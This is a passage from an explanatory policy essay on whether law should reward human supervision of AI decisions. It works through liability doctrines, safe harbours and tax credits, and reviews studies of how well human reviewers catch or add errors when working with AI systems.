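# Rewarding human supervision of AI: liability protection, credits and what supervision achieves

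## Human supervision, liability and the rewards a regulator can offer

Rewarding human supervision of AI means treating a decision more leniently when a person supervises the AI system behind it than when the system decides alone. A legislature might shield the supervised decision from some lawsuits, exempt the system from some regulatory requirements, or cut the taxes of the company that employs the supervisor. Some laws and bills already include versions of these rewards. The idea appeals because many people distrust machines that make decisions about them, and companies want to know their legal position when something goes wrong. The weakness is that a company can put a person's name on a decision to which that person contributed nothing.

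### One refusal, three arrangements

Suppose a 78-year-old American woman breaks her hip and, after surgery, moves to a nursing facility to learn to walk again. Her doctor asks her health insurer to pay for three more weeks there. The insurer's AI system compares her record with those of earlier patients, predicts that she could go home in four days, and recommends that the insurer refuse the request.

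The example is an ordinary one. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports a survey of 93 insurance companies in 16 states in *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). Of the health insurers that responded, 84% used AI or machine learning for tasks such as deciding in advance whether to cover a treatment. The estate of one patient, Gene Lokken, sued UnitedHealth in 2023 over an algorithm called nH Predict. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that the suit has survived a major challenge and forced the company to hand over internal information.

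The insurer can handle the AI's recommendation in three ways. With a human in the loop, a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect, so the insurer holds back every refusal until a doctor has opened the file and approved it. With a human on the loop, refusals go out automatically while a doctor watches how many requests the system refuses, and for which conditions, and can reverse a case or stop the system. If nobody reviews the refusal letter before it goes out and nobody monitors the system, the system is fully autonomous. The patient may still appeal, and a person may hear the appeal, but by then the refusal has taken effect and she may already be at home.

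The first two differ in what happens when the doctor does nothing. No refusal goes out with a human in the loop, but the refusal stands with a human on the loop. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) list this among a designer's choices: the machine either acts unless someone halts it or waits for a positive instruction. They also complain, with reason, that "human in the loop" now reassures people without informing them. Part of the trouble is that the phrase has meant different things in different fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the person prevents harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an attack, and to machine learning, where the person supplies feedback or labels data. In the machine-learning sense, someone who labelled training data for the insurer's system was "in the loop" without ever seeing the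 hip patient's file.

Even the strict sense of "in the loop" covers only who must approve an output, not how carefully they must review it. In one lawsuit described in the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), members of a private health plan allege that an algorithm let the insurer's doctors deny claims in batches, without meaningful review. If the allegation is right, those doctors were in the loop but their review was nominal, meaning that it existed on paper but they rarely examined or changed the output. Meaningful review needs someone with the knowledge, information, time and authority to change the outcome. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), goes further and includes improving the quality of decisions in the definition. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations,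 the EDPS would have the deployer treat the system as if it operated autonomously.

Companies have reasons to move away from case-by-case approval. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a human in the loop is today's default, and many expected a shift to a human on the loop as confidence in the systems grows. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that companies save on supervisors' wages, and that networks of AI agents make so many decisions in succession that reviewing them all becomes impractical. A reward for supervision would offset some of that saving, but it is harder to say whether it should, because a company may drop its supervisors either because they are expensive or because they were not catching anything.

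### The legal ideas, applied to the hip patient

Suppose the refusal was a mistake. The patient goes home too early, falls, and breaks the hip again. She could seek compensation from the developer, which built and sold the AI system; the deployer, here the insurer that used it to decide her case; or the reviewer, the doctor who approved the refusal.

Under negligence she must show that one of them was careless. *Torts Syllabus Fall 2025* (Lidsky, 2025) describes negligence as conduct below the standards the law sets to protect others against unreasonable risks of harm. The insurer might have been careless in buying an untested system, or the doctor in approving the refusal without reading the file. The legal publication Lawfare explains that the general duty of care covers injury to people and property, while narrower duties cover other kinds of harm. The second fracture therefore fits a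 negligence claim better than the bill for three weeks of care does. Patients who have sued insurers over AI-driven refusals have relied on breach of contract and on state laws against unfair or deceptive business practices, among other claims.

Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes even if it was not careless. Weil gives the example in *Your AI Breaks It?* of a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off your hand. The neighbour pays, however good the cage was. Weil would apply the same rule to developing frontier AI. In the hip patient's case, the company would pay for a wrong refusal whether or not a doctor had read the file. The doctor would still be worth employing if that led to fewer wrong refusals, but the company could not defend itself by citing the doctor as proof of care.

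Product liability is a form of strict liability aimed at manufacturers. The patient would have to prove that the AI system was defective, for instance in its design or warnings, and that the defect caused her injury. She would first have to show that software counts as a "product", and many American courts have held that it does not. The Congressional Research Service reports that some courts now disagree, including the one that heard *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot and an underage user. That court allowed claims about the chatbot's design, such as its alleged lack of age checks, but dismissed claims about what the chatbot had expressed. A claim about a prediction that a patient will be fit to go home in four days would not fit clearly into either category.

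Comparative fault divides the loss among the people responsible for it. If a jury sets the patient's damages at $100,000 and finds her 20% responsible because she ignored advice to use a walking frame, she recovers $80,000. Juries may also have to compare the conduct of several defendants, and the casebook publisher H2O warns that such comparisons are far from clear when the defendants played very different roles. Human supervision adds a reviewer who could also be blamed, which is one reason a developer may welcome it even where it catches few errors.

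The remaining ideas would give legal protection in return for supervision. A safe harbour shields a party from some liability if the party meets stated conditions. The University of Texas School of Law's *Safe Harbors Aren’t Safe For All* (2025) gives the example of E-Verify, a federal database that more than a million American employers use each year to check whether a new employee may legally work. An employer who used it faces no penalty if the employee turns out to have been ineligible.

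An affirmative defence lets a defendant win, or pay less, even if everything the claimant says is true. PropertyCasualty360's *Comparative fault as a defense in products liability subrogation* (2014) treats the claimant's own fault as a standard example. The defendant has to prove the defence. In American product cases, the usual standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026).

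Under a rebuttable presumption, a court that knows one fact assumes a second until someone disproves it. Nolo's *Presumption* describes this as shifting the burden to the opposing party. If the insurer shows that a doctor reviewed the refusal, the court presumes reasonable care, and the patient has to show otherwise.

These differences matter if the doctor spent forty seconds on the file. Under a safe harbour whose only condition is approval by a licensed doctor, the insurer wins. Under an affirmative defence of meaningful review, the insurer has to prove that forty seconds was enough, and any failure to record the time counts against it. Under a presumption of reasonable care, the patient can use the forty seconds to rebut the presumption, but only if she can find out about them, so missing records hurt her. Younger notes in *Burdens of Proof and Presumption* that the US Supreme Court also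 limits presumptions by requiring a rational connection between the proven fact and the presumed one. If reviewers change almost nothing, the connection between a doctor reviewing the file and the insurer taking care starts to look weak.

Presumptions can also favour the injured person. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the EU's revised Product Liability Directive includes presumptions of defect and causation when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

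### What a regulator can offer, and to whom

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) sorts responses to harm from AI agents into ordinary liability (the stick), immunity in exchange for safeguards (the carrot) and no-fault compensation for victims (the net). Ordinary liability already gives the insurer some reason to supervise its AI, because a doctor who catches a wrong refusal may save it a lawsuit. Those who would leave ordinary liability alone start from this incentive. A reward adds something only where the incentive is too weak, or where supervision has benefits that the insurer does not receive.

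The main kinds of reward look like this in the hip patient's case.

| Reward | What changes | Who could receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from damages | The patient recovers less, or nothing, from the protected party | Developer, deployer or reviewer |
| Scope exemption | The system escapes duties, such as audits or explanations, that a fully autonomous one would carry | Developer or deployer |
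| Smaller fine | The regulator finds a violation but reduces the penalty because doctors reviewed the refusals | Usually the deployer; the developer where the law fines developers |
| Tax credit | The insurer subtracts part of its reviewers' wages from its tax bill | Usually the deployer |
| Cheaper liability insurance | The company that insures a party against lawsuits charges it a lower premium | Any party that buys cover, including a doctor |

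Credits are financial or regulatory benefits for supervision, such as smaller fines, tax reductions and lower premiums. They leave the patient's right to sue untouched. Protection from damages limits that right, so the patient bears a loss that the insurer or the developer would otherwise have covered. Morse (2024), in *The Truth About Safe Harbors*, calls such losses to outsiders collateral harm and considers them especially likely when intermediaries put the safe harbour into practice. An insurer that stands between the legislature and the patient is such an intermediary. Taxpayers fund a tax credit, which at least spreads the cost. A liability insurer has its own money at stake and should, in principle, cut the premium only if it expects supervision to reduce claims.

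A scope exemption is the easiest reward to grant and the easiest to abuse. Wilson and colleagues give two European examples. Certain rights under the EU's data protection regulation apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, and a proposed AI liability directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. They argue that the directive's exclusion rewarded companies for claiming to have a human in the loop while staying vague about what that person did.

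Who receives the reward matters as much as what kind of reward it is. The developer can improve the system, the deployer decides how many doctors to employ and how many files each must clear in a day, and the reviewer controls only how much attention each file gets. Protecting the developer doesn't give the doctor more time with the hip patient's record. Proposals differ on whom to protect. A US Senate bill, described in VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, would protect developers and leave the professional who uses the tool liable. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) instead proposes shifting liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it.

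Paying an insurer a bonus for having a doctor decide adds nothing where the law already requires it, though a bonus for better review might help. Illinois allows only a "clinical peer" to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and four states passed bills in 2025 against AI refusals by insurers, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). KFF notes that ERISA, a federal law on employee benefits, would probably block such state rules for health plans that private employers fund themselves, and most workers with insurance through an employer are in self-funded plans. A federal tax credit could reach those plans.

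### Three reasons to pay for a supervisor, and a rival

The most common reason for rewarding supervision is that a person will catch the AI's errors. For example, the doctor reads the file, sees that the patient lives alone on the third floor, and approves the three weeks. A second reason is that reviewing preserves human judgement. If doctors stop deciding such cases, fewer of them will be able to do so when the system fails or when someone needs to check it. The third reason is that paying for reviewers supports jobs.

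Advocates can easily confuse these aims, and an arrangement can serve one of them while failing the others. If ten doctors each sign a thousand refusals a year and change none, the arrangement preserves ten jobs but catches no errors. A single specialist who re-examines a well-chosen sample might prevent many wrong refusals but preserve almost no employment. Doctors who reliably correct the AI this year may be worse at deciding without it after five years of starting from its answer. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) list biased automated decisions and the economic harms of automation as separate categories. They argue that the more precisely lawmakers identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it, the more likely an intervention is to work.

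Each reason therefore needs its own evidence. To show that supervision reduces errors, researchers have to compare the AI alone with the AI plus a doctor on the same files, check both against independent answers, and count the good recommendations the doctor spoils as well as the bad ones the doctor fixes. To test the claim about judgement, they have to test doctors without the AI repeatedly over years. To test the claim about employment, they have to compare staffing at companies that receive the reward with staffing at similar companies that do not, which would not show whether the hip patient got the right decision.

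The main rival view is that the law should reward measured safety, whether or not a person was present. Some commentators go further and want the law to remove humans from certain decisions altogether; *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) cites the legal scholar Orly Lobel as one of them. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that human decision-makers have their own biases, and returning decisions to them can sacrifice speed, cost savings and perhaps accuracy. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and machines working together did significantly worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. An article in the JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, argues that it is false to assume the human can intervene, and that developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are technically robust.

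Under a measured-safety rule, the regulator could draw a random sample of the insurer's refusals every quarter and have independent doctors decide each case afresh, without seeing the AI's recommendation. If the share of wrong refusals stayed below a set limit, the insurer would earn its protection regardless of how many reviewers it employed.

Measuring errors is difficult. Doctors disagree about what is medically necessary, so the "right" answer depends partly on who sits on the panel. A low average error rate can hide errors that fall mostly on unusual patients. The sample also comes from last quarter's system, which the developer may have updated since. Supporters of supervision can argue that a doctor who reads each file offers some protection against these gaps, but testing that claim takes the same sampling and the same independent panel. A regulator that has done this already knows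 the error rate and could tie the reward to it directly. The case for rewarding a person's presence is therefore strongest where nobody can measure errors well, or where the aim is to keep doctors practised or employed.

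## Testing whether a human reviewer improves the decision

Comparing the error rate of the AI alone with that of the AI plus a doctor shows what the doctor adds. A regulator also needs to know how often doctors err on the same cases when they cannot see the AI's prediction, in order to decide whether the hip patient's insurer should be using the AI at all.

Researchers usually don't measure how the AI performs on its own. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 measurements of how people perform with and without generative AI, and only 171 of them came with a measurement of the AI working alone. Without that measurement, a study can show that AI helps people but not that people improve on the AI's results, which is what supervision would be rewarded for.

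### Errors corrected and errors added

A reviewer corrects some of the AI's wrong outputs but also makes some of the right ones wrong. In a hypothetical example, an AI decides 1,000 requests for care, 100 of them wrongly, and three doctors each review all 1,000.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs corrected (of 100) | Right outputs spoiled (of 900) | Outputs changed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
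| Careful doctor | 40 | 10 | 50 | 70 |
| Overconfident doctor | 40 | 60 | 100 | 120 |
| Nominal reviewer | 3 | 1 | 4 | 98 |

The careful doctor and the overconfident doctor both have a catch rate of 40%, meaning they find and correct 40% of the AI's errors. But the careful doctor reduces the total number of errors by 30, while the overconfident doctor increases it by 20. Their override rates, the share of all outputs they change, are 5% and 10%. A regulator who paid for overrides would therefore pay the overconfident doctor the most, even though that doctor does the most harm.

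Review helps only if *c* × *e* is greater than *s* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the share of cases the AI gets wrong, *c* is the share of those errors the reviewer catches, and *s* is the share of right outputs the reviewer spoils. If the AI errs in 10% of cases and a doctor catches 40% of the errors, review helps only if the doctor spoils less than 4.4% of the right outputs. If the developer cuts the AI's error rate to 2%, that limit drops to 0.8%. The careful doctor in the table spoils 1.1%. With the better AI, this doctor would be just as skilled but would have fewer errors to correct and more right outputs to spoil, and so would correct 8 errors in 1,000 files and add about 11.

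The arithmetic gives all errors equal weight, which a regulator may not want to do. A patient who is wrongly refused care can suffer a second fracture, whereas the insurer pays for three weeks of care if the request is wrongly approved.

In real cases, some outcomes are also never observed. If the insurer refuses the three weeks, nobody learns how the patient would have done with them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) addresses it in a study of bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A scoring formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses an arrested person's age and criminal history to recommend either cash bail or release on a signature. The researchers showed the recommendation to the judge in about half of 1,891 cases, chosen at random. Nobody can observe how a person who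 had to post cash would have behaved if released on a signature. But random assignment makes this unknown the same, on average, in both groups, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's. The county never let the formula decide alone, but the researchers could still calculate upper and lower limits on how it would have performed.

Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it 5.6 percentage points more often but left the judge's error rate unchanged. The formula alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model in the judge's place would also have done worse. A rule that rewarded supervision for beating the unsupervised machine would reward it in Dane County, even though the judge did just as well without the machine. The regulator therefore needs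 the person's unaided error rate too. Courts elsewhere also seem to gain little. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that AI tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Reviewers facing wrong or unfair outputs

Other researchers have deliberately given reviewers wrong outputs. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether experts correct a machine as readily as they correct a colleague. More than 1,300 Greek teachers each read a piece of student work next to a score of five out of ten that the researchers knew was wrong. Dolan (2026) explains in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* that a checklist showed which parts of the answer were right, so the work plainly deserved either an eight or a two, and that a label attributed the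 five to either an AI system or a fellow teacher. The researchers then measured how far each teacher's final grade was from the correct one.

The remaining gap was 22% larger under the AI label when the work deserved an eight, but the label made no detectable difference when the work deserved a two. The teachers apparently took harshness in a machine as a sign of competence, although they said they considered AI less fair and less competent than a colleague, and most did not want to use it. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology deferred most. Qualifications may therefore be a poor guide for choosing reviewers.

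A wrong refusal of care is also a harsh error, so if the pattern carries over from schools to insurers, it would work against the hip patient. But the 22% only compares how teachers responded to the same wrong score under two labels. A teacher who thought an AI had given a five and raised it to a seven still improved the grade. Because every score in the experiment was wrong, it couldn't show whether teachers would make correct scores worse.

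An experiment by European Commission researchers allowed reviewers to do harm as well as good. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each choose between job or loan applicants in 12 pairs. The applicants came from 528 people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers therefore knew how well each applicant would have turned out, and paid the professionals based on how their choices would have turned out. A third of the professionals decided alone, a third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told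 these last two groups which AI they had.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, though they did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. Without AI recommendations, they favoured women. The fair AI removed that gap, while the discriminatory AI turned it into a preference for men and also pushed choices against Italians. The reviewers therefore let the AI's bias through and also overrode useful recommendations, partly to suit their own preferences. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI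 interaction on discrimination* (2025) also suggests showing reviewers data on their own performance and biases, which would cost little.

A smaller result may be the most discouraging for a regulator. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people to predict how others had done in a mathematics test, with a recommendation from either an algorithm or an equally accurate person. Participants who had to accept the recommendation unchanged chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and the share was 7 percentage points higher among those who could adjust it. Their adjustments made the estimates less accurate on average, although for the algorithm's recommendations alone the loss was small enough to be chance. In a summary for an Oxford law blog, Sele and Chugunova add that people were less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors than those with small ones,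 and changed them by less when they did. The participants were students with only a short profile to go on, so doctors might well do better. But a badly designed reward would have much the same effect as the right to intervene did here, making people readier to accept a system without making its decisions more accurate.

### What newer models have changed

The *AutoAnalysis* team's 2024 meta-analysis, which Wilson and colleagues cite, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older, non-generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) highlights a finding that matters for regulation: collaboration helped more where the human was initially better than the AI, and involving a human often made results worse where the AI was already better.

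Chatbots that explain themselves and answer questions haven't closed the gap on average. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 update covers only generative AI and an almost entirely new set of studies. In it, people with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The results vary enormously between experiments, which include writing tasks as well as decisions, and AI agents did the update's searching and data extraction with only small human audits. An average like that can't provide a reliable answer for hip patients. It does shift the burden of proof to any company that says its reviewers improve on its AI, because that company is claiming to beat the usual result.

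Newer models help doctors make diagnoses. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians included the correct diagnosis among their answers in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed the same 40 cases before and after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. Accuracy rose from 59% to 83% among senior doctors and from 42% to 69% among less experienced doctors. These results compare doctors with and without AI, so they don't show whether the doctors improved on what the AI would have achieved alone.

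*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) compared people without AI, people with AI and AI alone on difficult written cases of kidney disease. The 97 participants, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, had the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of answers without AI and 57.5% with a suggestion from OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%.

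The doctors in the AI group committed to an answer before they saw the suggestion, so the researchers could see how the 20 points were lost. In 178 answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors switched in 85 of them and kept a wrong diagnosis in the other 93. Misplaced trust in GPT-5 explained little of the loss, since only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after the doctor saw an incorrect suggestion. As reviewers of GPT-5, these doctors made the final answers worse by rejecting correct suggestions.

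Before seeing any suggestion, the trial's AI group scored 25.4%, well below the 37.2% of the doctors who worked without AI throughout. Perhaps they tried less hard because they knew help was coming. Whatever the reason, a study that only compares the same doctors before and after AI advice, like the orthopaedic one, can overstate the AI's contribution.

Two other trials of diagnosis found the same order among the three arrangements. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases with or without GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Bentegeac and colleagues also cite a trial by Everett and colleagues, which tested two ways of building AI into a doctor's work. The measures differ between rows, so results can be compared only within a row.

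| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentegeac and colleagues, kidney cases | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| Goh and colleagues, general diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, general diagnosis | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |

Written cases make the AI look better than it would in practice, because somebody has already selected and ordered the relevant facts. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a systematic review in which language models beat humans in only 33% of head-to-head comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. The review covers models older than today's. Still, an insurer's files are more like a real hospital's than like a written case, so the regulator would have to test the AI on those files.

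### Why reviewers miss errors

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) points out that average scores with and without AI cannot explain why the combination falls short. The best-known explanation is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when available evidence contradicts it. Prison staff in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to predict which inmates will reoffend, and they agree with it 96.8% of the time, even though fewer than one in five of the inmates it flags go on to reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* suggests that the screen's design may partly explain this agreement. Staff see the system's assessment first and then press one button to validate it or another to modify it, so they never have to state their own judgement.

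Even specialists can't be relied on to catch an AI's bad suggestions, though experience helps. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside what they believed were an AI's suggestions. The first ten suggestions were always correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. These figures don't predict the failure rate in a clinic, because real systems err far less often than 12 times in 40 and nobody's health was at stake in the experiment.

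An AI can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers found 71% of a set of cancers unaided, but 39% when they used an AI that had failed to mark those cancers. A rule that requires doctors to examine every flagged file would not prevent such misses.

Telling reviewers that AI makes mistakes may not be enough to protect them from those mistakes. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, worked with suggestions from a language model. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions in half the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The training did not fully protect the doctors from wrong suggestions, but it may have helped somewhat, as the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

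Fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads make careful checking harder, and so does the rarity of errors. If the AI is right 98 times in 100, a doctor who approves everything unread will also be right 98 times in 100, and may go for weeks without any sign of a problem. A doctor who does read each file will find that doing so almost never changes the decision.

Reviewers miss some of the AI's errors because they make the same ones. A doctor who decides 90% of files correctly would catch 90% of the AI's errors if the two made mistakes independently, but both may have learned from the same literature and be looking at the same record. If the same detail misleads both, the doctor can catch far fewer than 90% of the errors.

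*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a related mistake among 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against a panel of five specialists. Seeing its predictions brought the radiologists' assessments 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure. In the model that best fits the data, radiologists give the AI too little weight and also wrongly treat its prediction as independent of what they have already seen.

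An invented example illustrates the second error. A radiologist thinks the odds of disease are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A shadow on the X-ray triples the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. The AI also reports that the odds are three times higher, based entirely on the same shadow. The radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 43%. A radiologist who treats the AI's report as independent evidence would triple the odds again, to 9 to 4, or 69%. If the threshold for ordering further tests is 50%, that radiologist would order them only because the shadow was counted twice.

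Some faults are also invisible to anyone reviewing single cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before outsiders had evaluated it. When researchers checked it across 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors had seen those alerts one patient at a time, and Sánchez notes that no one can judge a model's performance across a population that way. A person on the loop who could see the totals would have had a better chance of noticing these faults.

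### Where a reviewer adds something

Reviewers can help most when they know something the AI does not. In the chest X-ray experiment, Agarwal and colleagues gave some radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used, and their assessments moved 4% closer to the specialists'. The hip patient's doctor is in a similar position if a phone call reveals that the patient lives alone on the third floor. But on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.85, and a statistical formula that made the best use of both the AI's prediction and the radiologist's scored 0.88, so even a radiologist who combined the two perfectly would have added only 0.03. Radiologists would also lose some of their advantage if the developer later gives the AI the clinical history.

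Forming a judgement before the AI can influence it also seems to help reviewers. The kidney specialists did this, and almost none of them abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. A breast-screening study called ScreenTrustCAD went further and hid the AI's result while two radiologists read each mammogram. The AI acted as a third reader, and any mammogram it scored above a set risk level went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had picked it out. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this did better than conventional reading. It also costs more, since the radiologists do all of their old work and some more. An insurer that bought AI to save doctors' time will not volunteer for that, which is at least an argument for a subsidy where the benefit is real.

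Asking the AI to explain its answers is a less certain remedy. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations, although their data cannot show that the explanations caused the gain. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors given a standard answer or a list of possible diagnoses were not clearly more accurate than doctors working without AI, though the format of the advice made a large difference overall. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can raise a clinician's trust without helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

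The strongest evidence favours sending human reviewers the cases that most need review. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 105,934 women, half of whom had this standard reading. For the other half, an AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Mammograms that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to only one. The AI also helped the radiologists spot suspicious findings.

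Radiologists in the AI group detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% in the standard group, and both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The trial's main measure was the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings, because a screening programme that found only harmless tumours could otherwise appear effective. There were 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. This result showed that the new arrangement was no worse by the trial's standard, but the difference was too small to show that it was better. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

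No woman in the trial was screened by AI alone, so the results can't show how much the radiologists added. Other evidence suggests that they could add something. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* applied the same version of the software to Norwegian mammograms and found that it gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had detected at screening. Under the Swedish arrangement, detecting the remaining 13% or so would have depended on a single radiologist. A newer version gave its top score to 93.5%, which would leave fewer cancers dependent on that radiologist.

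Agarwal and colleagues would divide the work more sharply. Their radiologists combined AI predictions with their own knowledge so poorly that the best arrangement sent most cases either to a radiologist working without AI or to the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' broader data give weak support for dividing the work, since teams in which the human and the AI handled different parts of a task did better than teams in which they didn't. A reward that requires a doctor's approval on every file would rule out Agarwal's division and discourage insurers from trying it. It would still allow the Swedish arrangement, as long as one doctor's approval was enough.

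### A test to pass before the reward

Wilson and colleagues advise anyone who hears of a human in the loop to ask what evidence there is of an effect. A regulator could require that evidence as a condition of the reward. The deployer would have to show that its reviewed decisions do less harm through error than the AI's decisions would without review, and less than its reviewers' decisions would without the AI. If an insurer passes only the first half of the test, its doctors improve on the AI's decisions but the AI doesn't improve on theirs, as with the judge and the formula in Dane County.

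To compare reviewed decisions with the AI alone, an independent panel has to judge only the files where the reviewer changed the AI's output, because review can't change the number of errors in the rest. That is 50 of every 1,000 files for the careful doctor in the table above, and 100 for the overconfident one. The panel must not know which answer came from the AI. Counting how often the doctor and the AI agree can't replace this comparison, because the AI's answer may have influenced the doctor's. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 online consultations in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time, but they had access to the list when they chose.

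The other half of the test takes more work, because the insurer has to hide the AI's prediction from its doctors in a random sample of files and have the panel judge the results. A regulator who also wants the catch rate needs the panel to review files the doctor left unchanged, which is expensive because errors are rare. If the AI errs in 2% of cases, 1,000 files contain about 20 errors. A doctor who caught eight of them could have a true catch rate between 19% and 64%.

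The reviewers in the test should be the insurer's ordinary doctors, working at their ordinary pace. Hand-picked specialists with an afternoon for each file would probably pass, but they won't be reviewing the hip patient's file. The sample should include enough unusual patients to show whether the doctors help them or only the typical ones. Testing single decisions is not enough for AI agents that work through many steps. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) cut the share of failed AI research projects from 72% to 16%, but they added human approval points and fixed computer code together, so the whole improvement cannot be attributed to human approval.

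A pass should also expire when the developer substantially changes the system, and the deployer should then repeat the test. Doctors who improve on this year's AI may do harm when they review next year's, as the careful doctor did once the error rate fell to 2%. An insurer whose doctors fail the new test would lose the reward because its AI had improved. The insurer will object, but its patients would by then be safer without the review.

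## Defining the human review that earns lighter regulation

None of the main laws that reward human supervision requires an insurer to show that its doctors improve its decisions. Legislators have instead defined what counts as human involvement, and a company that meets the definition avoids duties it would have if the machine decided alone. Because this kind of scope exemption is all or nothing, companies have good reason to do exactly as much as the definition requires.

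Suppose the insurer's doctor spends 50 seconds reviewing the refusal in the hip patient's case. The doctor is licensed, trained on the AI system and allowed to overturn any recommendation. In that time the doctor reads the prediction that the patient can go home in four days and a one-paragraph summary of the case, then approves the refusal. The doctor does not open the physiotherapist's notes, which record that the patient cannot yet climb stairs. Several of the laws exempt or don't cover health insurers, but one can still apply their tests to this doctor.

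### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

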